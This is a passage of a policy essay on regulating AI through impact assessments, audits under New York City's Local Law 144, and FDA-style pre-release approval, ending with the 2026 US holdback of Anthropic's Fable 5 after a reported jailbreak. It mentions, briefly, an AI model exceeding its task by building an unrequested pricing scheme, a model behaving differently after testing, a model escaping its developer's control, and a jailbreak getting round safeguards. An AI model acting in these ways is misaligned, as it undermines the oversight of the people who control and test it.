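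Ball's other main objection is that people designed these assessments in the mid-2010s for narrow AI systems, which make one kind of decision over and over. He thinks they are defensible for such systems, and gives the example of a bank that wants to predict which loan applicants will repay. The bank would probably train a simple model on its past loans, and those records may reflect old discrimination. Until 1974, for instance, a US bank could refuse a woman a loan unless a man co-signed it. The bank knows what the model is for, what data went into it and what could go wrong. The project is already slow and expensive, and the bank is used to regulation, so another study adds little delay or expense.

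A general-purpose model such as ChatGPT has no fixed use. One business might use it to answer customers, draft proposals and write invoices, and under some bills each use could need its own assessment. Most of the bills make the business using the model responsible for the assessments, though the developer usually knows far more about the model. Ball adds that the bills define their scope loosely. Under a failed Connecticut bill, he says, even plumbers and electricians might have counted as providers of essential services.

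### The dentist who has to describe the tool before trying it

Ball works through an example using the wording of Colorado's law in a later Hyperdimensional essay, *Impact Assessments are the Wrong Way to Regulate Frontier AI*, which he wrote after the November 2024 election.

A dentist with a small practice asks a new AI model for help with invoices and routine forms, and gives it sample paperwork and a few made-up patient records. Within seconds the model completes the forms and designs a system that could cut the office's paperwork time by 80%. Without being asked, it also builds a statistical model to predict each patient's future dental needs, and uses this to propose a pricing scheme that it estimates would raise revenue by 11% to 14%.

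The scheme might change what patients of a particular age or race pay, even if the dentist doesn't intend it to. Colorado's law covers systems with a "material legal or similarly significant effect" on the cost or terms of health care, so the dentist has to write an impact assessment and a risk management plan.

The assessment must describe the system's purpose, intended uses and benefits, but the dentist doesn't yet know what the model can do or how far to trust it. The dentist would find out by using it in the practice, but may not do that until the assessment is written. Ball calls this a Catch-22. The dentist can revise the assessment later, but every revision means more paperwork, and the practice must always have a fixed plan for a tool that is useful because it is flexible.

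The trap is easier to escape than Ball suggests. Filling in invoices doesn't determine a patient's care or its price, so the dentist could probably adopt the paperwork system without an assessment and learn a lot about the model from using it. The dentist could also test the pricing scheme on old or invented records without affecting anyone. The duty to do an assessment would matter once the scheme was about to set real prices, and by then the dentist could explain the scheme's purpose. One commenter on the essay thought it irresponsible to change a business that much without understanding how the system works, whether or not an impact assessment is the right check. Colorado's exemption for small businesses may also cover this practice.

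Ball's argument is more convincing for a company with thousands of employees. They may put the same model to hundreds of uses, and someone has to work out which of those affect a customer's access to a loan or a patient's treatment. Ball predicts that management will centralise decisions about AI, send each proposal through cautious committees, monitor what staff do with the tools and avoid changing a plan once it is in place, all of which would slow AI's spread through the economy. These predictions are plausible, but Ball offers no measurements to support them. A legislature could reduce the problem by listing uses that need no assessment, as NEPA's categorical exclusions do for minor federal actions.

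Ball would instead exempt general-purpose generative models completely and limit the definition of discrimination to intentional acts. The exemption would free the dentist to experiment. But it could let a bank avoid an assessment by using a chatbot to judge loan applications, while a bank using a simple statistical model for the same purpose would still have to write one. Since the risk to applicants comes from the decision, exempting harmless uses makes more sense than exempting a whole type of model.

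### Who controls what an assessment says

While Ball worries that assessments will burden companies, Selbst worries that companies will control them. Only the people who build a system have the information and expertise to assess it, so any law requiring assessments gives them a lot of discretion over what to examine and record. Companies also want to make money and avoid being sued. Selbst expects these pressures to make it hard, at least at first, to get companies to consider social harms early in the design process.

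Outside assessors might not solve this, because they depend on the industry for their fees and for a reputation as easy to work with. Selbst doesn't think full publicity is the answer either. Companies that have to publish everything may write vaguely to keep information from competitors and critics. He also considers NEPA's public comment process too slow and burdensome to impose on private firms without good reason.

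He still thinks assessments are worth having. The record they create can help later investigators even if many companies only partly comply, and the habit of writing things down may slowly change how the industry works.

Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *A relationship and not a thing*, are less willing to rely on companies' cooperation. They argue that when a company answers only to a regulator, the regulator gradually adopts the company's priorities. Environmental assessments avoid some of this because the public can challenge a study in court as inadequate, which forces agencies to meet a minimum standard of care. Metcalf and colleagues want people affected by AI to have similar rights to see the documents and contest them. They note that companies otherwise have a reason not to look for harm, since a company that knows about a danger can be liable for failing to act on it.

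NEPA's history supports this account, but the threat of lawsuits also helped make its environmental studies so long. Companies will have the same reason to pad AI assessments if outsiders can challenge them in court, though a company may lose nothing by writing a thin assessment if nobody can challenge it.

### What happened in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 gives the best evidence so far on how companies respond to this kind of requirement. It applies to employers that use automated tools to choose among job applicants or decide on promotions. The employer must hire an independent auditor every year to check the tool for bias by sex and race, publish a summary of the results, and tell applicants that it uses the tool. The comparison is imperfect because the audit measures how a tool has treated people, while an impact assessment tries to predict harm. But both depend on a company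 examining its own system and putting the results in writing.

The auditor's main calculation compares selection rates between groups. If 50 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants advance to the next stage, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives an "impact ratio" of 0.8. Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, federal agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum.

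In autumn 2023, a few months after the law took effect, 155 students at Cornell University looked for these documents on the websites of 391 employers. They spent up to 30 minutes on each, about as long as a determined job seeker might, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants (Wright et al., 2024, *Null Compliance*). Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about shops or restaurants.

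The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human judgement. Two companies could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether it is covered, and outsiders can't check. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because a missing report might mean that the employer has no such tool, thinks the law doesn't apply, or is ignoring the law. When the researchers asked employers about their results, 26 replied, and 23 said they were not covered.

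The audits that employers did publish looked suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, perhaps most, tools on the market would fail that rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then chose not to post it. Wright and colleagues can't prove that employers hid bad results, but employers had a reason to. A published ratio below 0.8 could help an applicant or a federal agency bring a discrimination case, and such a case could cost far more than the city's fines, which have a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year.

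If the employers with the worst results are the ones that stay silent, the public record will make hiring tools look fairer than they are. This is a problem for Selbst's hope that a partial record will still be useful.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) found much the same thing in a larger search, *Auditing the Audits*. They spent hundreds of hours collecting every public audit they could find up to November 2024, which came to 44 reports covering 116 audits. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had a public audit, although an industry report says that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, which often includes automated screening. Many audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Most reported ratios that satisfied the four-fifths rule, but Gerchick and colleagues show that the tools could often fail it once the missing applicants are counted.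 The audits also used measures that didn't match how employers use the tools.

Passing an audit may mean little. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports on a Stanford study that found hiring tools can pass a bias audit while still discriminating by race and role.

The city did little to correct any of this. New York State's Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one problem in its review of 32 companies, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. They also made test calls to the city's complaint line, and 75% never reached the department.

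All 32 companies had already published an audit, since the department took their names from lists that Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled. An employer that published nothing was less likely to attract attention than one that tried to comply. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but refused to start looking for violations that nobody had complained about, according to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. It said it had seen no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. (Timko and Schmidt work for a consultancy that sells these audits.)

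Enforcement may now become stricter. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November warning from the law firm WilmerHale to its clients, describes a department with a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a particular interest in decisions made by algorithms.

### Canada and Europe

Under a 2019 directive on automated decisions, Canada's government requires its own agencies to complete an AI impact assessment. The form is far shorter than an environmental impact statement. An agency answers about 60 questions, most of them multiple choice, before it builds a system and again before the system goes live. Each answer scores points, and the total places the system at one of four risk levels. The agency must take more precautions at higher levels. The government publishes the written answers online.

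This design removes much of what made NEPA slow. The agency knows it has finished when it has answered all the questions, and the score determines what it must do next. Selbst objects that a fixed form can only find problems its designers anticipated. Agencies must report whether a system uses personal data, for example, but not why they chose that data or what might follow from the choice. He illustrates the danger with a satirical paper that applies standard tests of fairness and transparency to an algorithm for choosing which elderly people to turn into food. The tests could show whether the selection was unbiased, but not that the project itself was monstrous.

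A short form doesn't guarantee compliance either. In 2021 Canada's privacy commissioner found that the defence department had bypassed the federal rules when it used AI, according to a newspaper report that Selbst cites. A single case can't show how often this happens.

Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, has required a comparable study since 2018. A company must write a data protection impact assessment before it handles personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The assessment describes what the company plans to do with the data, why this is justified and how it will reduce the risks. European officials interpret "high risk" broadly, and some legal scholars think almost every machine-learning system needs an assessment. Others point out that a company may have to do one just to show that it doesn't need one. NEPA's environmental assessments often serve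 the same purpose.

Companies don't have to publish these assessments, or even a summary, so outsiders can't count them or judge their quality as they can with environmental impact statements. The public can't tell whether many companies are writing long, useless documents or nothing at all. The European system therefore provides much less evidence for either side than its size would suggest.

Privacy assessments in the United States suggest that a loosely defined duty produces very uneven work. Selbst cites a study of two federal agencies that both planned to use radio-frequency identification chips, the kind found in passports and access cards, but wrote vastly different assessments.

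### Delay or empty compliance?

So far the usual failure has been empty compliance. New York City's Local Law 144 could delay the use of hiring tools, because it forbids employers to use one that has not been audited within the past year (Mayuga 2025). In practice, an employer without an audit can carry on, since no official has to approve the tool and the city rarely checks. Wright and colleagues list waiting for an auditor as one of seven possible reasons for a missing audit report, but they could not tell how common it was. The clearest delay was to the start of the law itself, which the city postponed twice.

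Some evidence supports Ball's prediction that paperwork will discourage people from using AI. One of the 26 employers that replied to Wright and colleagues had stopped using its tools for New York jobs but still used them elsewhere. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also found employers that avoided the tools altogether, even though the city wasn't enforcing the law. Nobody has measured how many did so. If the tools they gave up were biased, the law may have worked as intended, but cautious employers may equally have given up good ones.

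Whether assessments become long and defensive probably depends on how they affect a company's legal risk. In New York, publishing a bad result creates evidence for a lawsuit, so employers have a reason to publish nothing. Colorado's presumption of reasonable care gives companies a reason to document the required steps thoroughly, whether or not they reduce the risks. A law that punished companies for gaps in their assessments, as judges punished agencies under NEPA, would probably make the assessments much longer.

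### When AI writes the assessment

Ball doubts that the dentist could rely on the model to write the assessment, because the model comes with a warning that it makes mistakes and the dentist isn't equipped to check a legal document. Ball also suggests, half seriously, that an AI-written risk plan might itself affect patients enough to need its own assessment.

Cheap drafting weakens the complaint about cost, especially for small businesses that can't afford a consultant. It saves less when most of the work is collecting data and testing the system. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe building software at Eticas, an algorithm auditing firm, to automate compliance with Local Law 144. They still ran into problems with the data's reliability and with which groups it covered. Software that calculates an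 impact ratio instantly still can't recover the race or sex of applicants who never gave it.

Faster writing would not have saved much of the time that environmental projects lose to public comment and lawsuits. It could even make those stages slower, because a company can add hundreds of pages with little effort and an opponent can use AI to search them for omissions. Regulators and judges would have more to read unless they used AI as well.

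Automation also undermines one reason supporters wanted assessments, which was to make the people who design a system think about whom it might hurt. A developer who has a model fill in the form can skip that step. AI may be more useful after a system is running. Another reader of Ball's essay proposed that the AI could track how its decisions affect different groups and suggest corrections once a year. The dentist would then have a record of what patients paid under the new prices, which a regulator could check against the practice's accounts.

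## Would licensing or approval before release cause long delays?

A company that must write an impact assessment can release its product once the document is finished, but one that needs approval must also wait for a regulator to agree. US regulators take roughly a year to decide on a new drug and often five years or more on a new aircraft or reactor design, while AI developers release new models every few months. In early December 2026, the best model that anyone could download was about three months behind the best closed ones. A 30-day review would be shorter than that gap, but during a two-year review American users would be waiting for models that foreign developers had long since overtaken.

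### How approval differs from assessment

A backlog at the regulator holds up only the companies that need its approval. Their products stay off the market until the regulator approves them, unless the law makes permission automatic after a deadline. Under Colorado's law and the EU's rules for general-purpose models, a company can go ahead without a reply from the regulator.

The regulator also judges the product as well as the paperwork. A sound study is enough under NEPA, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States, can reject a drug with a flawless application if the drug harms patients or doesn't work. The FDA can therefore eventually determine whether a drug is safe and works, but it needs good evidence about the drug itself, which takes years to collect.

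A government could require a licence at several points. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, describes how Microsoft might need one for the data centre where OpenAI trains its models, while OpenAI would need a second to train a model and a third to release it. The early licences would address dangers that arise before release, such as a foreign government stealing a model from a badly secured data centre. Companies would also have to wait for each licence. Smith, an analyst at the research organisation RAND who favours considering licences, thinks speed may be the most important quality an AI regulator can have.

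### An "FDA for AI"

Advocates of approval often cite the FDA as their model. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines how well the agency's methods would suit frontier models. Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, has also written a history of the FDA.

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a veto: the regulator uses the test results to decide whether a company may continue. The veto improves the tests, because a company that needs permission has to run them the way the regulator wants. It also makes companies test more, since the regulator usually demands stronger evidence than they would gather on their own. Drug companies earn most from their newest products, so they have a lasting reason to keep the regulator's trust. Carpenter and Ezell think the main cost of the system is the testing rather than the agency's decision.

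This arrangement depends on knowing what the product is. A drug is the same molecule after approval, but a developer can retrain an AI model after release, customers can adapt it to their own data, and other software can give it new abilities. Any of these changes may alter the risk, so the regulator has to decide which ones need a new approval. The FDA can also pool evidence from thousands of patients because they all took the same drug, whereas an incident with one version of a model may reveal little about another.

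Drug regulators also know roughly what to look for. Many drugs strain the liver, for instance, and researchers have standard ways to measure the damage and estimate how often it will occur. Nobody has comparable statistics on AI catastrophes, and some possible harms may be ones nobody has imagined. AI developers rely heavily on red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into dangerous behaviour. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to financial regulators' stress tests before the 2008 crisis, which didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave well during a test and differently afterwards.

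AI risks can spread in ways that most drug risks can't. A failed drug that is never released harms nobody, but a thief can copy and run an unreleased AI model, or a rival can build a similar one. A regulator who acts only at release may be too late. Developers can also move to countries with weaker rules, and a disaster there could spread to other countries. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think that countries need to agree on common rules much more for AI than for medicines.

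Enforcing the rules would also be harder for AI than for drugs. Drug companies have to register a product with the FDA before testing it on people, and hospitals and outside scientists take part in the trials. An AI developer could train a model without telling anyone, although the owners of large data centres would probably notice how much computing power it used. Close supervision also takes a lot of staff. Carpenter and Ezell note that US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022.

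Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for effective approval of AI models may not exist yet, but they don't rule it out. The FDA acquired its powers gradually. From 1906 the federal government could inspect drugs already on sale and remove dangerous ones. It began reviewing drugs before sale in the 1930s. By 1962 scientists had developed better trials, and that year Congress required companies to prove that their drugs worked. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that AI regulators could follow a similar order, first using registration and incident reports to learn what goes wrong and how to measure it. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that require developers to report serious incidents.

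AI regulators could also borrow the FDA's use of early indicators. The agency approves many cancer drugs because they shrink tumours, without waiting to see whether patients live longer. A test that reliably predicted dangerous behaviour in a model would shorten AI reviews too, but Carpenter and Ezell regard the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk as perhaps the biggest obstacle to approval. They also admit that regulators who learn step by step will learn too late if the first serious accident is a catastrophe, which may be a reason for strict rules from the start.

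### How long approval takes for drugs, aircraft and reactors

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, writes that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European regulatory process. Trials take up most of that time. Once a company submits its results, the FDA aims to decide on a new drug within about a year, or eight months if the drug has priority.

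The FDA's most famous success came from delaying approval of thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept asking for more data on it in 1960 and 1961. Doctors then discovered that it had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, very few of them American. But a long process doesn't catch everything. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. A study led by an FDA scientist estimated that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

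Regulators also lose much of their leverage once they approve a product. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that after five years the makers had completed 26 (31%) of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised.

The Federal Aviation Administration takes five to nine years to review the safety of a new aircraft, according to Castro's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, a May 2026 article from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. Much of the review overlaps with the manufacturer's own design work and test flights, so it adds less than five to nine years of delay.

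The FAA has too few engineers to check everything itself, so it authorises some of the manufacturers' employees to approve parts of the design on its behalf. This is called delegated certification. Boeing's 737 MAX went through this process as an update to an aircraft the FAA first approved in 1967, so the reviewers concentrated on what had changed. Boeing applied in 2012 and got approval in March 2017.

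One change was software called MCAS, which pushed the plane's nose down if a single sensor indicated the nose was too high. During development Boeing made MCAS much more powerful, and key FAA certification engineers later told government investigators that they hadn't known. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people. The FAA then grounded the MAX for 20 months.

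An AI model's next version is more like the MAX than like an all-new aircraft. Checking only the changes would save a lot of time, but it would fail as it did with the MAX if a developer left out the change that mattered. The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills would use licensed private auditors, called independent verification organizations. Unlike Boeing's delegated engineers, these auditors would not be the developer's own staff, though they would still depend on developers for their fees.

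The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took six years to certify a small reactor designed by the American company NuScale. NuScale applied at the end of 2016, the commission's staff finished their safety review in August 2020, and the certification became final in January 2023. Even with the certification, a customer would have needed a licence for a particular site. NuScale's first planned power station, in Idaho, was cancelled later that year as its costs rose.

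Licensing is only part of the reason that American reactors take so long. The owners of the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied in 2008 to build two new reactors and received their licence four years later, but the second reactor didn't enter service until 2024. Licensing also didn't prevent the worst accident at a US commercial reactor, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had licensed that reactor the year before.

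An AI review could be much shorter than reviews in these other industries, provided that the regulator knew what to test and was willing to end the review. The other reviews take a long time mostly because the physical work is slow. AI testers don't have to recruit patients or build a prototype, and they can run thousands of copies of a model at once. A long review can also miss a fatal flaw, as the five-year review of the MAX did.

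### Why regulators keep asking for more

A regulator may go on testing long after it makes sense to stop, because people blame it for a bad approval but rarely for the benefits they lost while they waited. Suppose, for example, that a new model would be worth $200 million a month to its users and has a 2% chance of causing $10 billion of damage. If another month of tests would cut that chance to 1.5%, it would prevent an expected $50 million of damage (0.5% of $10 billion) but cost users $200 million, so it wouldn't be worthwhile.

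A regulator who expects blame only for the damage will ignore the $200 million and order the extra month. When that month ends, the regulator will have the same reason to order another, as long as more testing reduces the risk at all. The developer has the opposite bias, because it earns money from the release and might never pay for most of the damage. The regulator may still be right to wait. If the possible damage were $100 billion, the extra month would be worthwhile because it would prevent an expected $500 million of damage.

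A regulator may face less blame for delaying a drug than for approving a harmful one, because patients who die before a drug reaches the market may never have heard of it, while those harmed by a drug can testify before Congress. But people do sometimes blame regulators for delay. AIDS patients in the 1980s knew which drugs they wanted, and in October 1988 activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access. That same month, the agency issued new rules to speed up treatments for life-threatening illnesses.

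The FAA was too lenient with Boeing's 737 MAX before it became strict. After the first crash, the agency estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came less than five months after the first. Congress and the public blamed the agency, and Congress tightened the rules on delegating certification work to manufacturers. Boeing had expected approval for a smaller version, the MAX 7, in 2022, but was still waiting at the end of 2025. A problem with the engines' anti-icing system caused some of that delay.

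An AI regulator would hear more complaints about delay than the FDA usually does, because a few rich companies would know what each week of delay cost them and would tell politicians. That pressure might keep reviews short, or it might lead the regulator to trust companies as much as the FAA trusted Boeing. A serious AI accident would probably make the regulator more cautious, and reviews could then get longer even for models that had little in common with the one that failed.

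### The 2026 argument over approval

In April 2026 Anthropic announced it would delay the public release of its Claude Mythos model because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Trump administration officials began discussing a review modelled on the FDA's. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order that would require advanced AI to be "proven safe" before release. Two think tanks objected in May.

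Castro thinks the comparison with drugs is wrong. He regards AI models as information products, closer to software or publishing than to medicine, and notes that Americans have long rejected the idea that speech needs government permission. He also expects approval to become political. He points out that during Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War earlier in the year, a government with power over releases could have held up all of the company's new models. Meanwhile, foreign developers would keep releasing models, and anyone could download them. He would rather give CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, more money to evaluate models in cooperation with their developers.

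The comparison with speech is weak for a model that can break into computer systems by itself, because a book can't do that. The political danger is harder to dismiss, because the vaguer the approval standard, the easier it would be for officials to punish a company while claiming to protect the public.

The American Enterprise Institute's objection is mainly about what tests can prove. In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, Lyons (2026) argues that a drug's chemistry is fixed and its risks are measurable, while a language model can respond to a nearly endless range of requests in ways nobody can predict. Even developers with full access to their own models still can't stop them from producing made-up claims. He concludes that a government certificate would give people a false sense of security, and adds that approval costs would favour large companies over new ones.

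Carpenter and Ezell share much of this doubt about measurement. But Lyons also praises Anthropic for discovering the danger of Mythos through its own tests and giving a small group of companies access so they could strengthen their defences. An outside evaluator with the same access as Anthropic's staff could probably have found that danger too. A regulator could refuse approval when tests show that a model has a particular dangerous ability, even though tests can't prove that a model is safe in every situation.

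Lyons relies on reputation and lawsuits to keep companies careful. But Amodei, whose company is Lyons's main example, warned in November that people should not trust big technology companies to regulate themselves (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

In his June essay, Amodei compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if designed or operated badly. He would model AI regulation on agencies such as the FAA. A qualified outsider would test each model above a set amount of computing power, and the government could block or reverse its release. The tests would cover four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that makes the other three worse. He also wants protection against political favouritism but doesn't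 say what form it should take.

Aviation shows that an industry can progress under compulsory testing. Regulators had to approve all of today's airliners, which are far safer than those of the 1960s and burn much less fuel. But new designs come slowly. Boeing launched its last all-new airliner, the 787, in 2004. Aviation therefore doesn't show that an industry under such testing can progress at anything like the speed of AI.

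Amodei blames the seven or eight years of drug approval partly on regulators' pessimism about new drugs, and he fears that AI-designed medicines will overwhelm the system. An AI regulator could become just as pessimistic. Limiting it to four dangers would help, since its staff couldn't prolong a review by asking about a model's effects on jobs or education.

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) also argued for some deliberate delay. He called for developers to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up, and predicted that "progress will still seem fast". Critics reply that China would catch up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and agrees with him. Whether it is large enough depends on how long the precautions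 take.

### How a review compares with a three-month lead

The lead is easiest to measure against open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. An American approval system could do little about one released abroad. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open-weight model's score on a general index of ability and finds the date when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high.

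On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September, 93 days earlier, which is the gap of about three months. But Moonshot had released Kimi's files on 4 November, so Fable 5.1's lead had lasted only 64 days. This second figure is better for judging a hold, because it measures how long Anthropic had before an equally capable model was free to download.

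Suppose US law had required approval before release, and Anthropic had submitted Fable 5.1 on 1 September, the day it actually came out. If Kimi's release date had stayed the same, Fable 5.1 would still have come out 34 days before Kimi after a 30-day review, on 1 October. A 90-day review would have ended on 30 November, 26 days after Kimi's release. A two-year review would last until September 2028, nearly 22 months after Kimi's release.

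Other estimates of the lead are longer. The research group Epoch AI finds that open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the gap at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Private tests may be the better guide, since developers can't train their models on questions they haven't seen. The table subtracts the length of each review from three estimates of the lead, using the midpoint of nine months for the private tests.

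| Lead over open-weight models | After a 30-day review | After a 90-day review | After a two-year review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 days (Raschka, for Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 34 days ahead | 26 days behind | 22 months behind |
| 4 months (Epoch AI's average) | 3 months ahead | 1 month ahead | 20 months behind |
| 9 months (private tests) | 8 months ahead | 6 months ahead | 15 months behind |

By all three estimates, the developer would still be ahead after a 30-day review but not after a two-year one. Whether it would still be ahead after 90 days depends on which estimate is right. Raschka's figures for earlier releases also vary widely. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind the closed models when it came out, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind.

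A foreign developer can also compete without giving its model away. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi on 23 October, 12 days before it released the model's files, at half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Fable 5.1's lead was 52 days when measured to the start of those sales.

Part of a review could happen before the planned release. Raschka notes that companies may reach a given score privately before they publish a model. If Anthropic had given evaluators access to Fable 5.1 in mid-July, 45 days before it was ready to launch, a 90-day review would have ended on 16 October, 19 days before Kimi's files came out. This works only if the model hardly changes in its last weeks of development, because otherwise the evaluators would be testing a version that nobody would use.

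Frequent releases could also create a backlog if every version needed its own 90-day review. By Raschka's dates, Fable 5.1 came out 84 days after Fable 5, so it would have been ready before the review of Fable 5 had finished. A regulator with one team per company would fall further behind with each version, even if it met every deadline. It could review only what changed in each version, but that would risk repeating the FAA's mistake with the 737 MAX.

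A hold on release delays public access, but it needn't slow the developer, which can use the finished model to help build the next one. The draft SAFE AI Act would go further and have evaluators test models before the company's own staff used them. Suppose a company needs six months to build each generation with the help of the last. It could build six generations in three years, but only four if each had to wait 90 days before anyone could use it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes this kind of delay deliberately, with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build its successor.

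All these figures leave out any effect that holding back American models would have on foreign developers' timetables. If those developers learn from American models, for example by training on their answers, a hold would slow them down too. The scores also measure general ability, so Kimi could match Fable 5.1 overall and still be much worse at writing a cyberattack. In that case, a hold on Fable 5.1 would keep its cyberattack ability away from attackers for longer than 64 days.

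Delaying the release of an American model does little to prevent misuse once a foreign model has the same dangerous ability, because attackers can use the foreign model instead. A longer delay could still be justified if the danger came from the American model itself, such as a tendency to escape its developer's control. But if the worry is cyberattacks, defenders need access to the unreleased model before an equivalent one appears, so that they can find and fix security flaws before attackers exploit them.

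## What happened when the US government held back models in 2026?

In June 2026 the US government held back new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, although no law required the companies to get its approval. Anthropic took Fable 5 offline for 19 days, and OpenAI could offer GPT-5.6 to only about 20 organisations for 13 days. The government followed hardly any procedure, whereas NEPA's critics complain of too much. Officials published no standard and held no hearings, and the companies negotiated with them in private until they were satisfied.

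### The June order

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review of models with advanced hacking abilities. The National Security Agency (NSA), which runs electronic intelligence, would use classified tests to decide which models were powerful enough to be covered. Developers could then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners", which officials would help choose.

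A May draft of the order had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The 30-day limit covers only the first stage. The order sets no limit on the second, when the trusted partners have the model but the public does not yet.

The order ruled out using the review to create a compulsory licence. It also created no rights that anyone could enforce in court.

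### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking requests, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. Anthropic had told the government several times about the launch and officials hadn't objected, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

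On 11 June Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards. At least five other companies also called. The Anthropic source said that at 1 p.m. the next day, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models.

Anthropic kept both models available. At 5:21 p.m. it received an export control order barring all foreign nationals from using them, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the order gave no specific details of the security concern. The company couldn't check its users' nationality quickly enough to comply, so it cut off access for everyone that night.

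The government didn't publish the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies a 2018 export control law as the most likely basis. That law lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never one as broad as this.

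Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to get the models back. The NSA and CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, decided that the company's first changes weren't good enough, a US official said in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Anthropic then made more changes, and one agency head after another approved them.

The fixes included a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens users' requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. The extra blocking made the restored product slightly worse for users than the original.

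Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos from 26 June. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. DW reported that, in return, the company agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for future models. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls.

### The government's reasons

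Officials argued that the jailbreak gave users dangerous hacking abilities (Fortune, 2026), and they also blamed Anthropic's response. David Sacks, a presidential adviser, wrote that Amodei had refused either to fix the flaw or to withdraw the model (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*). A senior White House official called the controls "a last resort" after hours of pleading with the company (Bracy, *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*). Officials may have had another reason, since *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that they suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos.

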